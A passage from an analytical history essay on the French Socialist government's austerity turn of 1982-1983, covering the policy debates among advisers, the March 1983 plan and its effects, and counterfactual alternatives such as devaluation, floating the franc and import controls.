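Politicians also had reasons to make their own part look better. Delors, a possible candidate for president in 1995, presented himself as the pioneer of austerity. According to Fulla, he dwelt on the plan of March 1983, which his own aides and Mitterrand's had designed, and gave less attention to the plan of June 1982, which was mainly the work of Mauroy's staff. Attali wrote in his diary that the memo Mauroy had hidden from him matched his own analysis. Yet Peyrelevade remembered Attali as an obstacle, and Attali's note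 of May 1982 shows that he was willing to let the franc float. The notes written at the time are a better guide to what each person thought, though they too were meant to persuade.

### How the supporters of austerity gained ground

To study how opinion shifted, Eloire recorded where the 34 people stood on the budget and the currency at three dates, and classed them as supporters of expansion or austerity.

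| | May 1981 | June 1982 | March 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| For expansion | 14 | 11 | 9 |
| For austerity | 6 | 17 | 21 |
| No known position | 14 | 6 | 4 |

On the narrower question of leaving the EMS, he found that eight people were in favour in March 1983, 16 were against, and ten had views he could not establish.

He then compared their backgrounds on eleven points, such as age, education, career and role in the Socialist Party, and used a statistical method to place people with similar backgrounds close together on a chart. The early supporters of austerity were mostly young senior civil servants from the elite state colleges, while supporters of expansion tended to be older and to have made their careers in politics. Over the next two years, people with backgrounds like those of the early austerity supporters tended to join them. Eloire explains this by homophily, the tendency of similar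 people to come to share opinions. He thinks Fabius, Attali and Rocard were particularly influential because they had both elite civil service training and political standing, and so could deal with both sides.

His count of 14 people who moved from expansion to austerity cannot be right as it stands, because only 14 supported expansion in 1981 and at least one of them, Chevènement, never moved. Some of the people he counted probably had no known position at first. This does not affect the general trend.

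Finally, Eloire mapped the ties between people, linking two of them if they belonged to the same office or if his sources described a friendship or alliance between them. The number of links grew from 67 in 1981 to 89 in 1983. By his index, the number connecting people in different institutions grew from about 15 to about 54. The share of possible links that existed rose from 11 to 36 per cent among supporters of austerity and fell from 24 to 20 per cent among its opponents.

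The second comparison depends heavily on how Eloire defined a link. The evening visitors met for months, but he did not systematically link them to one another, because they were so varied and he found no sign that they worked together between meetings. If he had counted attendance at those meetings as a link, the group would have looked more united. He is probably right that the visitors cooperated less than the advisers, since they never produced a common programme. But the network figures partly reflect that judgement, so they are not independent proof of it.

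### Three explanations

Eloire and Dallery used the archives to test three explanations of the turn: that the external constraint left no choice, that the Socialists had converted to free-market economics, and that a group of advisers talked Mitterrand into it.

They accept that the constraint was real but deny that it was decisive, because the trade balance was already recovering in 1983. That recovery is much clearer in hindsight. By March the advisers had seen a record deficit and only faint signs of an upturn abroad, so their fear was reasonable even if it proved exaggerated. Warlouzet gives this fear of a financial crisis more weight, and the tone of the December notes supports him.

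The archives contain little evidence of an ideological conversion. Stasse argued like a Keynesian in one passage and like an opponent of Keynes in another. On a Treasury note he scribbled a sarcastic cheer for monetarism, the doctrine that governments should control inflation by limiting the supply of money. Jean-Baptiste de Foucauld, an adviser at the finance ministry, was upset when colleagues called him a monetarist. In March 1983 Guigou drew up a sheet with two columns, "Thatcher" and "Us", to show how the Socialist plan differed from British policy, for example by protecting the purchasing power of people on low incomes. She is unlikely to have made the sheet if she wanted to copy Margaret Thatcher, but it also shows that she expected the comparison.

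Eloire and Dallery add organised persuasion to the two older explanations, and conclude that all three played a part. The notes show advisers in different offices repeating the same arguments, sharing papers and lobbying ministers. But the four people whose files Eloire and Dallery used all wanted to stay in the EMS by 1983, and their papers naturally contain more about their own efforts than about Riboud's conversations with the president.

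Accounts also differ on how Mitterrand reacted to the advisers' unity. Attali thought their resistance had impressed him, but Guigou remembered him putting their agreement down to their shared education. Persuasion probably worked best on the people around him. Once Mauroy and Delors were firmly against floating the franc and Fabius and Bérégovoy had wavered, Mitterrand would have had trouble finding a government to do it.

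### Stasse's advice in July 1983

In May 1983 Stasse complained that the government was letting the country believe in an alternative that did not exist, but in late July he recommended an alternative to Mitterrand.

The political scientist Matus Halas found Stasse's notes in the presidential archives and told Fulla about them. Stasse advised Mitterrand to take the franc out of the EMS discreetly during the summer break and to modernise French industry without European limits on economic policy. He argued that the March measures had steadied the currency enough for the government to change tactics, and said that Guigou agreed. When Halas asked Stasse and Bianco about the notes, both insisted they remembered nothing of the kind.

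Conditions had improved since March. Officials at the May meeting of the Community's central bank governors noted a large return of capital, as traders reversed the early and late payments they had made before the realignment, according to minutes in the ECB archive (1983). France had also obtained its Community loan. Leaving the EMS in March, when traders were already selling francs, would have looked like a defeat, but in July the government could have chosen its moment. Guigou had based her February warning on France's inability to borrow without conditions, so she could have changed her mind without contradicting herself.

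Stasse's own argument of 3 March is harder to reconcile with his new advice, because a cheaper franc would have raised prices and import bills in July too. Either he thought France could now afford those increases, or he had never considered them a decisive objection.

His notes suggest that the advisers' certainty applied to the spring of 1983 and was less a matter of principle than it sounded. They also qualify Eloire and Dallery's account of defending the franc as an end in itself. Stasse had helped make it one in March 1982, but sixteen months later he was treating EMS membership as a tactic the government could drop once the danger had passed. The evidence for Guigou is thinner, because only Stasse's word connects her to the proposal. She was at least still following the question in October, when she annotated a record of a meeting at which the economist Jean Denizet said an exit at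 the end of the year would not cause a steep fall in the franc.

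## What the government gave up and what it kept

The plan Delors announced on 25 March 1983 was the government's third round of austerity in eighteen months. By then ministers had stopped trying to create jobs by raising demand and had ended the practice of tying wages to past inflation. But they kept nearly all the social reforms of 1981 and 1982, and the companies they had nationalised stayed in public hands until the right returned to power in 1986.

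### From a spending freeze to a forced loan

The freeze of October 1981 covered 15 billion francs, about 0.5 per cent of national product according to Fulla. A month later Delors called for a pause in social reform, as the Socialist prime minister Léon Blum had done in 1937. His call infuriated Mitterrand and Mauroy. The freeze made little difference to total public spending, which grew by 5.9 per cent in volume in 1981 and 5.6 per cent in 1982, according to INSEE.

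The plan of 13 June 1982 changed policy much more. The government set inflation targets of 10 per cent for 1982 and 8 per cent for 1983, and froze prices and most incomes for four months. An earlier article by Fulla, quoted by Eloire and Dallery, gives six months, but other sources agree on four. When the freeze ended, negotiators could agree increases of at most 3 per cent. In the title of its press document, the government promised to reduce inflation "without breaking growth" while still fighting unemployment. Growth and jobs had been the main aims in 1981.

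The June plan also limited the public deficit to 3 per cent of GDP. The government kept to the limit even though the economy grew less in 1982 than ministers had forecast. INSEE attributes this partly to the government cancelling 10.8 billion francs of spending after the currency realignments and saving 3.5 billion through the price and income freeze. Isabelle Bouillot, a former budget director, told an Institut François Mitterrand conference that the government had chosen the 3 per cent rule to reassure its foreign partners. European governments later wrote the same figure into the Maastricht treaty.

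In its 1983 budget, prepared in the autumn of 1982, the government planned to slow the growth of public spending to 4 per cent in volume, the average under Barre from 1978 to 1980.

The third plan, in March 1983, set out how ministers would cut domestic demand by the promised 65 billion francs. The most detailed breakdown is in Blin's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Finances* (1983). Blin was an opposition senator and his report is hostile, but it uses the finance ministry's figures. The amounts are in billions of francs.

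| New revenue | | Savings | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced loan | 14 | Public enterprises | 12 |
| 1 per cent levy on incomes | 11 | State budget | 8 |
| Fuel tax | 5 | Social security | 4 |
| Charges on alcohol and tobacco | 5 | Loans to local councils | 2 |
| Earlier price rises for public services | 2.5 | | |
| Daily charge for hospital patients | 1 | | |
| **Total** | **38.5** | **Total** | **26** |

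New revenue made up about 60 per cent of the package, and Blin complained that the government was looking for more money when it should have been making drastic savings. The forced loan required taxpayers to lend the state a sum equal to 10 per cent of their income tax and wealth tax, on top of the tax itself. Mauroy said the poorest third of France's 22 million tax households would pay neither the loan nor the levy.

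Ministers asked parliament for the power to introduce the loan, the levy and the fuel tax by ordinance, without a separate vote on the details. Blin objected that an ordinary budget bill would have been fast enough, since the government of 1963 had passed its stabilisation plan that way. The Socialists had the votes to pass such a bill, so they used ordinances for speed and convenience.

INSEE explained the purpose of the plan with an accounting identity. Whatever French companies and the public sector borrow must come either from French households' savings or from abroad. In 1982 France needed to borrow 105 billion francs from abroad, up from 44 billion in 1981. Suppose companies needed 100 billion and the public sector 150 billion, while households supplied 145 billion, leaving 105 billion to borrow from abroad. The finance ministry divided the plan into 24 billion of extra household saving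 and 41 billion less public borrowing, which in this example would cut foreign borrowing to 40 billion. The fall could be smaller, because some households would pay the forced loan with money they would have saved anyway.

The government hoped to halve the trade deficit in 1983 and eliminate it in 1984. Blin cites experts who calculated that France would have to cut domestic demand by 40 billion francs to reduce imports by 25 billion. Imports would have to fall by more than 60 centimes for every franc of lost demand, which looks optimistic.

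### The end of wage indexation

Before June 1982 French wages generally followed past inflation. If prices had risen by 14 per cent, wages rose by about as much, which increased companies' costs and led them to raise prices again. After the freeze, the government told public employers to base pay rises on its inflation target instead. Most private employers followed, according to de Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry, who call this the "Delors rule". The Institut François Mitterrand credits Mauroy with the change and says Barre had not even dreamed of it.

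Suppose a worker earns 5,000 francs a month and the government's inflation target is 8 per cent, so her pay rises to 5,400 francs. If prices also rise by 8 per cent, inflation has fallen without reducing her standard of living. If prices rise by 10 per cent, she needs 5,500 francs to buy what she bought before, so her real pay has fallen by 1.8 per cent. Employees therefore bore the cost whenever inflation exceeded the target.

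The government made this more likely in March 1983 by introducing taxes and charges that raised prices. Blin expected them to add 0.7 or 0.8 of a percentage point to inflation. The historian Michel Margairaz told the institute's conference that tying wages to an inflation target the government then misses amounts to ending indexation, and he traced forty years of wage austerity to the change. From the summer of 1984, the government applied the same rule to social benefits.

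Company profits recovered as a result. The economist Lionel Zinsou told the conference that profit margins had risen from 25 or 26 per cent of value added to 32 per cent by 1986. Ministers hoped that companies would invest the money and hire people. De Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry conclude that wage-earners bore nearly all the cost of reducing inflation, since unemployment stayed high while the profit share kept rising. The new wage rule probably mattered more in the long run than the forced loan, which was temporary.

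### The reforms that survived

By March 1983 the government had turned many of Mitterrand's 110 Propositions for France into law, and it did not repeal them. Some later accounts nevertheless suggest that he cancelled his programme. Phenomenal World's *François Mitterrand's Austerity Turn* (2021), for example, says that he "abandoned the 110 Propositions for France in favor of austerity".

Retirement at 60, the fifth week of paid leave and the 39-hour week all survived, as did the 1981 increases in the minimum wage and family allowances. The Institut François Mitterrand says that the government never reconsidered or postponed these reforms, although some people wanted it to. Documents of the time support this account on the main points. In the enabling bill of April 1983, reproduced in the record of the Assemblée nationale, the government raised more money through the wealth tax by requiring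 those who paid it to subscribe to the forced loan. Chirac's government abolished the tax in 1986, and the Socialists introduced a similar one after returning to office in 1988.

The government also kept the nationalisations. At the end of 1982, nationalised companies accounted for 24 per cent of French industry's turnover and employed 20 per cent of its workers. In the 1983 budget, the government increased the new capital for these companies from 7.9 billion francs to 12.3 billion, and raised spending on civil research by 17.8 per cent in real terms. Chirac's government began selling the companies in 1986. By 1988 it had privatised twelve companies and banks with 530,000 employees, according to de Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry.

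Austerity made some reforms less generous. INSEE expected the growth of unemployment, health, pension and family benefits to slow sharply in 1983. Hospital patients now paid a daily charge. The working week stayed at 39 hours, although the Socialists had promised to move towards 35. But when factories closed, the government spent more on the people who lost their jobs. Fulla finds that the Mauroy, Fabius and Chirac governments all increased social benefits to ease the effects of industrial restructuring.

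The government gave up one of its best-known promises because of protests at home, not pressure from currency speculators or foreign governments. The education minister, Alain Savary, was preparing the single secular public education service that the Socialists had promised in 1981. Supporters of private schools, most of them Catholic, held huge demonstrations against it, and Mitterrand dropped the plan in July 1984.

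Austerity therefore limited new measures more than it reversed existing ones. Ministers could no longer hire large numbers of public employees, raise benefits well ahead of prices or use higher wages to stimulate growth. Reforms already in law were safer, partly because repealing them would have angered the unions and Socialist voters.

### Inflation, jobs and debt up to 1986

The policy brought inflation down. Blin reports that French inflation had fallen below 10 per cent by the end of 1982, and INSEE put it at 8.9 per cent for the year to March 1983, compared with 3.5 per cent in West Germany. By 1986 French prices were rising by less than 3 per cent a year. De Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry credit the new wage policy, tighter budgets and some luck, since oil prices fell steeply in 1986.

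Unemployment got worse after March 1983, when the rate was 8.3 per cent and about 2 million people were out of work. It stayed at around 9 per cent or higher for the rest of the decade. Over the year to March 1983, the number of unemployed had risen by only 2.7 per cent, compared with 32 per cent in West Germany, so the expansion and the new public jobs had probably protected French workers for a time. Training schemes also helped, and took in 600,000 young people over three years.

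Some economists had expected EMS membership to make lowering inflation less painful. If unions and employers believed the government would never again devalue to make up for high inflation, they might agree to smaller pay rises before unemployment forced them to. De Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry cite a study by Blanchard and Muet (1993), who looked for this effect in French wages. After allowing for the wage policy of 1983 and 1984, they found that wages responded to prices and unemployment much as they had before. The promise to defend the franc had not reduced the number of jobs France lost in bringing inflation down.

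After the March plan, forecasters expected no growth in 1983. The economy grew by 1.2 per cent that year, but growth did not exceed 2 per cent again until 1986. Industry suffered most. De Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry report that factory closures and mass layoffs accelerated after 1982 and 1983. Creusot-Loire, a large engineering group that the government had not nationalised, went bankrupt in 1984. Louis Gallois, a senior industry official at the time, later told the institute's conference that this was when many workers concluded that the government had gone back on its word.

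The trade deficit shrank, but more slowly than ministers had hoped. By Galeazzi and Duchaussoy's figures, it fell by about 39 per cent in 1983, and France still had a deficit in 1984. Some of the improvement came from economic recovery abroad rather than from the plan.

Fulla writes that France's "public deficit" remained at roughly 30 per cent of GDP between 1981 and 1983. This must be a slip. According to Blin, the deficit planned for 1983 was 117.8 billion francs, or 3 per cent of GDP. De Boissieu and Pisani-Ferry give 3.2 per cent for 1983, and say that it was the only year between 1974 and the early 1990s when the deficit exceeded 3 per cent.

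Fulla almost certainly meant the public debt, the total the government owed from all previous years. Even then, 30 per cent is a little high, because French public debt was a little over 20 per cent of GDP in 1981 and reached about 30 per cent only in the middle of the decade. The debt was low by international standards, as Fulla notes elsewhere, but that did not give the government the foreign currency it needed in 1983.

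### The political cost

The left did badly in the municipal elections of 6 and 13 March 1983. The second round took place twelve days before Delors announced the third austerity plan, so the plan's forced loan and new taxes cannot explain the result. By then voters had seen rising unemployment, two devaluations and the wage freeze of June 1982.

The later setbacks did come after the plan. In June 1984 the far-right National Front had its first national success, in the European elections. Mauroy resigned in July, after the demonstrations over private schools, and the Communists refused to join Fabius's new government. The right won the parliamentary elections of March 1986, and Mitterrand had to appoint Chirac as prime minister.

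Phenomenal World links the turn to all of this and to the long decline of the Communist Party and the CGT, the union confederation close to the party. Austerity very likely cost the left votes, especially in industrial towns. But the Communists had already lost many votes in 1981, and many union members worked in industries that had been cutting jobs since the mid-1970s. The Socialists recovered enough for Mitterrand to win a second term in 1988.

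### The argument over neoliberalism

Historians disagree about when policy changed and whether the new policy was neoliberal. In this debate, neoliberalism usually means a deliberate effort to give markets a larger role through privatisation, deregulation, free movement of capital and a smaller welfare state.

Several scholars, whose positions Fulla summarises and disputes, see 1983 as a decisive break in this direction. The political scientist Peter Hall originally treated the March plan as part of a longer sequence and kept the word "neoliberal" for Fabius's government, but by 1990 he wrote that "few decisions have had such significance". In 1994 Bruno Jobert and Bruno Théret called the plan the "republican consecration of neoliberalism". They argued that finance ministry officials had converted to free-market ideas in the late 1970s and now imposed them on elected politicians. Rawi Abdelal,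 who studies the history of global finance, argued that Mitterrand's failure had discredited Keynesian policy throughout Europe, and that a handful of French policymakers then did more than the United States to write the rules that freed the movement of capital. Contretemps' *Comment le PS engagea la France dans la voie néolibérale*, an extract from a book by the economist Bruno Amable, also holds the Socialists responsible for France's turn to neoliberalism, as its title makes clear.

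Fulla describes a gradual shift that began in late 1981 and ended with Fabius's appointment in July 1984. He thinks most of the changes that deserve to be called neoliberal came later. *Introduction. Un libéralisme économique français* (Descamps and Quennouëlle-Corre, 2022) opens a journal issue on Chirac's government. The issue's title is a question about whether 1986 to 1988 was "the French liberal moment".

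Two other historians reject the simple story of a neoliberal conversion but still think March 1983 was a break. Asselain (2018), in *L'incartade socialiste de 1981*, calls it a political rupture that reversed the government's priorities, although he finds strong continuity between the policies of the late 1970s and the 1980s. Warlouzet considers it a turning point towards free-market policies, but not neoliberal ones.

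The dates help to separate the claims that hold up from those that do not.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 1981 | Spending freeze of 15 billion francs |
| June 1982 | Price and income freeze, 3 per cent deficit limit |
| Late 1982 | Wages follow the inflation target |
| March 1983 | Austerity plan of 65 billion francs, exchange controls at their tightest |
| 1984 | New banking law, first easing of exchange controls |
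| 1985 | Regulated market in financial derivatives |
| 1986 | Start of privatisation, wider freedom to invest abroad |
| December 1989 | Decree ending the last exchange controls |

Austerity clearly began before March 1983, and people said so at the time. After the second devaluation, Bensaïd (1982) attacked "left-wing austerity" in *Les fruits amers de l'austérité de gauche*. A Sénat report on the 1983 budget has a chapter on *rigueur*. In his *Déclaration de politique générale* of 6 April 1983, Mauroy told deputies that the new measures extended the policy he had presented the previous November. Fabius now dates any turn to late 1981 or early 1982. Both men had reason to play down a change of course, but the budget figures partly support them.

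Late 1981 is too early a date for the reversal, however. Public spending grew almost as fast in 1982 as in 1981, and most of the expansion's cost fell in 1982, after Delors's freeze. The freeze showed what he wanted, but it did not change the direction of policy. June 1982 is a better date, because the government then put fighting inflation ahead of jobs, limited the deficit and began to change how employers set wages.

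The dates do not fit well with the claim that France took a neoliberal turn in March 1983. That month the government was forcing taxpayers to lend it money and limiting how much they could spend on holidays abroad. It still owned most of the banks and a large part of industry. Barre freed many prices between 1978 and 1981, but the Socialists froze them again in 1982. According to Drumetz, the government began to dismantle exchange controls only in 1984, once companies' finances and the balance of payments had started to improve. Pierre Bérégovoy then deregulated finance quickly as finance minister, against the advice of the Treasury, as Fulla notes. This is hard to reconcile with Jobert and Théret's account, which portrays the ministry's officials as the driving force.

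Those who see a break are more convincing about the consequences. Once the government committed to a stable franc, it needed low inflation, which it achieved largely by holding back wages. Drumetz explains that the confidence this policy built also made it safer to free capital movements later. The later reforms were not inevitable, since Bérégovoy could have kept tighter control of the banks and Chirac did not have to sell them. But the March 1983 decision made those reforms easier to adopt and the old policy much harder to resume.

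The Socialist Party took longer to accept this than the government did. Jospin called austerity a *parenthèse*, an interruption after which the party would return to its own policy. Fulla points out that he was justifying the plan of June 1982, although people usually connect the word with March 1983. In November 1982 Jospin urged the government to keep a "minimal dose of Keynesianism". In July 1983 he protested to Mauroy about a proposed 2 per cent tax on all incomes, because the rich and the poor would pay at the same rate. By November 1984 he was telling critics in the party, "We cannot return to the policy of the first period."

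## Whether France could have kept its programme

The Socialists might have kept creating jobs by raising demand if they had devalued heavily in 1981, but they would also have had to hold back wages, which they had not promised to do. By March 1983 France owed so much abroad that even the evening visitors expected to combine a floating franc with austerity.

### A large devaluation in 1981

In October 1983 the economist Jean Denizet said he regretted that France had not devalued by 15 to 20 per cent straight after the parliamentary elections of 21 June 1981. According to the record that Eloire and Dallery found in the presidential archives, he called the EMS a "machine for dramatising the inevitable" and blamed the lack of coordination between European economic policies.

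If the new government had devalued the franc sharply on taking office, it could have blamed the overvaluation on its predecessor. Traders would then have had less reason to expect another devaluation soon, and people who had moved money abroad before the election could have brought it home at a profit.

The government could also have made credit cheaper. Fonteneau and Gubian report that the authorities kept interest rates very high, especially between May and October 1981, to limit the outflow of money, and that many companies had trouble getting bank loans that year. The government was therefore trying to stimulate the economy through its budget while its high interest rates held companies back.

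France reached Denizet's exchange rate anyway. A fall of 15 to 20 per cent against the mark would have raised the price of a mark from 2.36 francs to between 2.78 and 2.95. The central rate was 2.83 after the June 1982 realignment and 3.07 after March 1983. But by then French prices had risen faster than German ones for almost two more years, which cancelled part of the gain, and the Bank of France had spent billions of dollars defending rates it later had to abandon. An early devaluation would also have started the J-curve sooner, and if the trade balance takes 12 to 18 months to improve, the benefits would have arrived in the second half of 1982, when the deficit was at its worst.

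The main danger was inflation. Imports were about 24 per cent of French GDP, and a devaluation of 15 to 20 per cent makes foreign currency 18 to 25 per cent more expensive. If importers had passed on the whole increase, French prices would have risen by 4 to 6 per cent on top of inflation of 14 per cent. Wages still followed prices in 1981, so companies' costs would have risen too, and French goods would have lost much of their new price advantage. Muet attributes about half of the later fall in inflation to the end of wage indexation, which the government did not attempt until 1982.

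Supporters of a large devaluation pointed to 1958 and 1969, when the trade balance recovered within months. The franc lost 17.5 per cent in December 1958 but only 11.1 per cent in August 1969, about the same as in the three devaluations of 1981 to 1983 combined. Counting West Germany's revaluations of the mark, the franc lost about 19 per cent against the mark in 1969 and 23 per cent between 1981 and 1983. Eloire and Dallery say the devaluations of 1958 and 1969 were far larger than those of 1981 to 1983, at 20 and 17.5 per cent, but they seem to have the dates wrong.

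The size of the devaluations therefore cannot explain why the 1969 devaluation went better. France devalued once that year, rather than three times as in 1981–1983, while its trading partners were growing, and the government restrained demand at home. Muet adds that exchange rates in 1958 and 1969 were fixed under Bretton Woods, so a devaluation changed the franc's value against all the main currencies. By 1981 the dollar, yen and pound were floating, and France could negotiate a rate only with its EMS partners.

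Zagamé, Maurice and Catinat (1986), in *Stratégie du taux de change et mesures d'accompagnement*, used INSEE's medium-term model of the French economy to work out how France could devalue without raising domestic inflation or initially worsening the external deficit. In the model, the government had to restrain earnings so severely that it then needed to support the economy in other ways. If it did so through productive investment, wage-earners eventually recovered the income they would have had without the devaluation.

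This is the best argument that a left-wing government could have devalued without abandoning its supporters. The Socialists wanted more industrial investment and could have provided it through the nationalised companies. But they would have had to ask workers for a pay sacrifice in their first summer in office, instead of raising the minimum wage by 10 per cent as they did. The definition of success was also strict. France had little foreign debt in 1981 and could have financed a larger deficit for a year, so it might have needed less restraint than the model implies.

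Such results also depend heavily on the model. In *Analyse de la variante dévaluation de Métricx*, Ralle and Bœuf (1988) found that when economists re-estimated Metric, another French model, its predictions for a devaluation changed more than most. Economists therefore could not have told Mitterrand with any precision how much a devaluation would improve trade.

Mitterrand refused for reasons that had little to do with such estimates. He objected to rewarding speculators and hurting the poorest, had promised in his programme to defend the franc, and valued the EMS as a European project. In September 1981 Stasse prepared a press briefing that described the EMS as an "oasis of monetary stability" and a symbol of European cooperation. The Germans were unlikely to agree to a devaluation of 15 to 20 per cent by a government about to raise wages and spending. Rocard and Chevènement wanted to devalue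 without asking, but that would have meant leaving the EMS in Mitterrand's first weeks as president.

### Floating the franc

If France had left the EMS, the Bank of France would no longer have had to buy francs at a fixed minimum price, so it could have kept its reserves for imports and debt payments. Betting against the franc would also have become riskier, because a floating currency can rise as well as fall. In late May 1983, after the third devaluation, White (1983) reported in the *Spectator* article *The price of Mitterrand* that people in Mitterrand's own entourage still supported leaving the EMS and raising tariffs. He thought floating would spare France a fourth devaluation and the cost of trying to delay it, but he expected the franc to plummet and essential imports to become much more expensive.

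Estimates of how far a floating franc would fall varied widely. In January 1983 Sautter expected about 10 per cent, only slightly more than the 7.6 per cent that the franc lost against the mark by agreement two months later. Mauroy feared a much larger fall, especially against the dollar, while by October Denizet expected no steep fall. The franc would have fallen less if the government had kept a tight budget than if it had floated the currency in order to spend more.

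EMS membership had not protected the franc against the dollar. Galeazzi and Duchaussoy record that a dollar cost 5.44 francs in 1981 and 7.61 in 1983, so the franc lost more than a quarter of its value against the currency in which France bought its oil.

INSEE calculated that a 10 per cent rise in the dollar would worsen France's external balance by 7 billion francs in the following quarter and add 0.3 per cent to consumer prices. The table applies this rule to Sautter's estimate and to two larger falls in the franc, starting from INSEE's assumption of 7 francs to the dollar. The last column shows how much the 90 billion francs that France borrowed abroad in 1982 would increase in franc terms if all of it were owed in foreign currency.

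| Fall in the franc | Francs per dollar | Worsening of external balance in the next quarter (billion francs) | Added to consumer prices | Added to debt (billion francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.78 | 8 | 0.3% | 10 |
| 20% | 8.75 | 17.5 | 0.8% | 22.5 |
| 30% | 10.00 | 30 | 1.3% | 39 |

The true costs would have been higher at first, because INSEE's rule covers only the dollar and a floating franc would also have fallen against the mark and other currencies. But the table shows why the size of the fall mattered. The trade deficit averaged about 25 billion francs a quarter in 1982, and France could probably have borrowed another 8 billion for a few months until exports picked up. A fall of 30 per cent, however, would have more than doubled the deficit just when lenders were becoming nervous.

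To stop such a fall, the government would have had to raise interest rates or reduce demand. Galeazzi and Duchaussoy therefore see the evening visitors' plan as a different way of carrying out austerity, not an alternative to it. They think floating would have brought more speculation and made austerity more necessary, although France would no longer have had to align its policies with those of its EMS partners. Some of the visitors also wanted to blame Europe, especially West Germany, for the change of course. Galeazzi and Duchaussoy conclude that France could have coped with the economic effects of leaving the EMS, but the damage to its relations with West Germany and to European integration would have been greater.

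The American economist Robert Eisner disagreed with the government's choice in a July 1983 report, which Rocard had commissioned as planning minister. Eisner wrote that an "obsession" with the payments deficit had led France into unwise austerity, and that France should have let the franc float to encourage growth and investment. He thought French growth and unemployment were similar to those of other rich countries, and expected trade deficits to persist elsewhere too. Eloire and Dallery take these passages from a book by Bruno Amable.

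Eisner was right that independent governments cannot keep their currencies tied together for long while following different economic policies, as the three realignments had shown. But a country with normal growth can still run out of foreign currency, and Eisner does not explain in the passages that Amable quotes how France would have paid its bills while the franc was falling. He also thought that France should have threatened to leave the EMS, but it had done so in March, and West Germany had raised the mark. Like Stasse's advice that July, Eisner's case for floating was stronger than it would have been in March.

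### The threat of the IMF

Guigou, Stasse and Sautter warned that France might end up borrowing from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The IMF lends foreign currency to countries that cannot otherwise pay for their imports or debts, and asks for changes in economic policy in return. Britain obtained a $3.9 billion loan after its 1976 crisis, and its Labour government agreed to cut planned public spending by £1 billion in the first year and £1.5 billion in the second. Italy obtained a smaller loan in 1977 and accepted limits on credit and on the state's deficit.

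Britain had floated the pound in 1972 and Italy the lira in 1973, so both currencies were already floating when the two countries turned to the IMF. Floating therefore did not guarantee that a country could avoid an IMF programme, because it still needed foreign currency to pay for oil and repay its loans. This is the strongest evidence in the advisers' notes for their warning.

It is less clear whether the IMF would have imposed harsher terms than France chose for itself. The cuts Britain agreed with the IMF were less than 1 per cent of national product in each year, while the French plan of March 1983 was about 2 per cent. This comparison makes the IMF look more lenient than it was, because Britain had already cut its spending plans earlier in 1976 and more than half of the French package came from extra revenue. But it suggests that French ministers had more reason to fear losing control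 of their policy than to fear harsher austerity. The Mauroy government could exempt the poorest households from the new levy and keep putting money into nationalised companies, both of which IMF officials might have objected to.

### Waiting for the world recovery

Alain Boublil wanted to keep supporting the French economy until growth returned abroad. Eloire and Dallery think this could have worked, because French trade responded mainly to incomes rather than to the devaluations. Exports would rise once incomes grew abroad, and imports would slow as the effects of the 1981 measures wore off.

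Boublil's proposal would have directly added less to the trade deficit than his opponents implied. He wanted to let the budget deficit grow by 1 per cent of national product, or about 39 billion francs, over two years. In Fonteneau and Gubian's simulation, each franc the government spent on the expansion in 1982 worsened the trade balance by about 45 centimes. At that rate, Boublil's extra borrowing would eventually have added about 18 billion francs a year to a trade deficit of 102 billion. That alone would not have caused the "cardiac arrest" that Guigou predicted within six months. She had better grounds for worrying about how traders and lenders would react to a larger budget deficit.

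Recovery did come, but more slowly than Eloire and Dallery suggest. In their text, they give the growth rates for 1984 as those for 1983. In 1983 the American economy grew fast, but West Germany, France's most important customer, grew only slightly faster than France.

Ministers had little reason to count on even this much. The American recovery that forecasters had expected in the second half of 1982 had not happened. In April 1983 INSEE believed that a recovery had begun and expected growth that year of 2 to 3 per cent in the United States, but only 0.5 per cent in the European Community. About 60 per cent of French trade was with European countries and another 30 per cent with countries outside the OECD. INSEE expected demand to fall by 12 per cent from oil exporters and by 2 per cent from other developing countries. It expected its index of world demand for French manufactured goods to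 rise only from 99.7 in 1982 to 99.9 in 1983. These forecasts proved too pessimistic, but ministers had relied on an optimistic forecast in 1981 and regretted it.

In mid-March, before the decision, the oil exporters' organisation, OPEC, cut its price by about 15 per cent, from 34 dollars a barrel to 29. Each dollar off the oil price saved France 5 billion francs a year, so the cut was worth 25 billion, but the dollar kept rising and offset most of the benefit. Galeazzi and Duchaussoy put France's net energy bill at 178 billion francs in 1982, 169 billion in 1983 and 187 billion in 1984.

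How much France would have had to borrow while it waited depends on how much the March plan reduced imports. Blin cited a calculation that cutting domestic demand by 65 billion francs would reduce imports by about 40 billion over a full year, which is as much as the whole improvement in the trade balance in 1983. If the plan worked that well, waiting would have left the trade deficit at around 100 billion francs, or around 80 billion if it worked half as well. *L'année 1983 à travers les comptes nationaux*, a review of that year's national accounts, attributes the improvement to both government policy and the better world economy, which makes the lower figure more plausible. It also notes that interest on foreign debt was becoming a heavier burden, and waiting would have added to it.

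France's reserves might just have lasted if traders had stayed calm. The current account deficit was about $1 billion a month in 1982. At that pace, the $17.6 billion France held at the end of January 1983 would have lasted until the middle of 1984, when exports were growing strongly. But the Bank of France spent more than $3 billion in one week in March, as much as the deficit used in three months. France could also have pledged some of its large gold stock for a loan, as Italy had done with West Germany in 1974, but traders might have taken that as a sign of desperation.

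Eloire and Dallery are therefore right that the world economy would eventually have helped, but France first had to get through another year on borrowed money. Lenders would have had to keep lending to a government that had rejected austerity, and France's partners to agree to another realignment or watch it leave the EMS. France could not have had the Community loan of May 1983, which it obtained by promising austerity. Boublil's strategy was possible, but it needed more luck than the government had had so far.

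### Limiting imports and tightening controls

France could also have tried to reduce its deficit by limiting imports directly. In the *Projet socialiste*, the party had wanted to hold imports to 20 per cent of national product, but they stood at 24.1 per cent of GDP. Reaching that target would have meant cutting them by about 160 billion francs a year, far more than the whole trade deficit. Since France could not quickly do without oil, most of the cuts would have fallen on manufactured goods, including the machine tools that French factories needed.

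Import controls were attractive because the government could choose which imports to restrict. Austerity saves foreign currency by reducing spending on imports, but it also reduces spending on French goods, which destroys French jobs. Limits on foreign cars or televisions would have turned some customers towards French products. But with less competition, French producers could also have raised their prices, and inflation was already a problem.

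The Treaty of Rome, which created the European Economic Community, banned tariffs and quotas between members but allowed temporary protection for a country in a payments crisis, under the supervision of the Commission and the other governments. France had used this exception to impose import quotas in 1968. Italy used it in 1974, when it required importers of many goods to deposit half the value of the goods, without interest, for six months. At an interest rate of 14 per cent, such a deposit would have cost a French importer 3.5 per cent of the price of the goods. France could have introduced this kind of scheme without leaving the Community, but it would have reduced imports only modestly.

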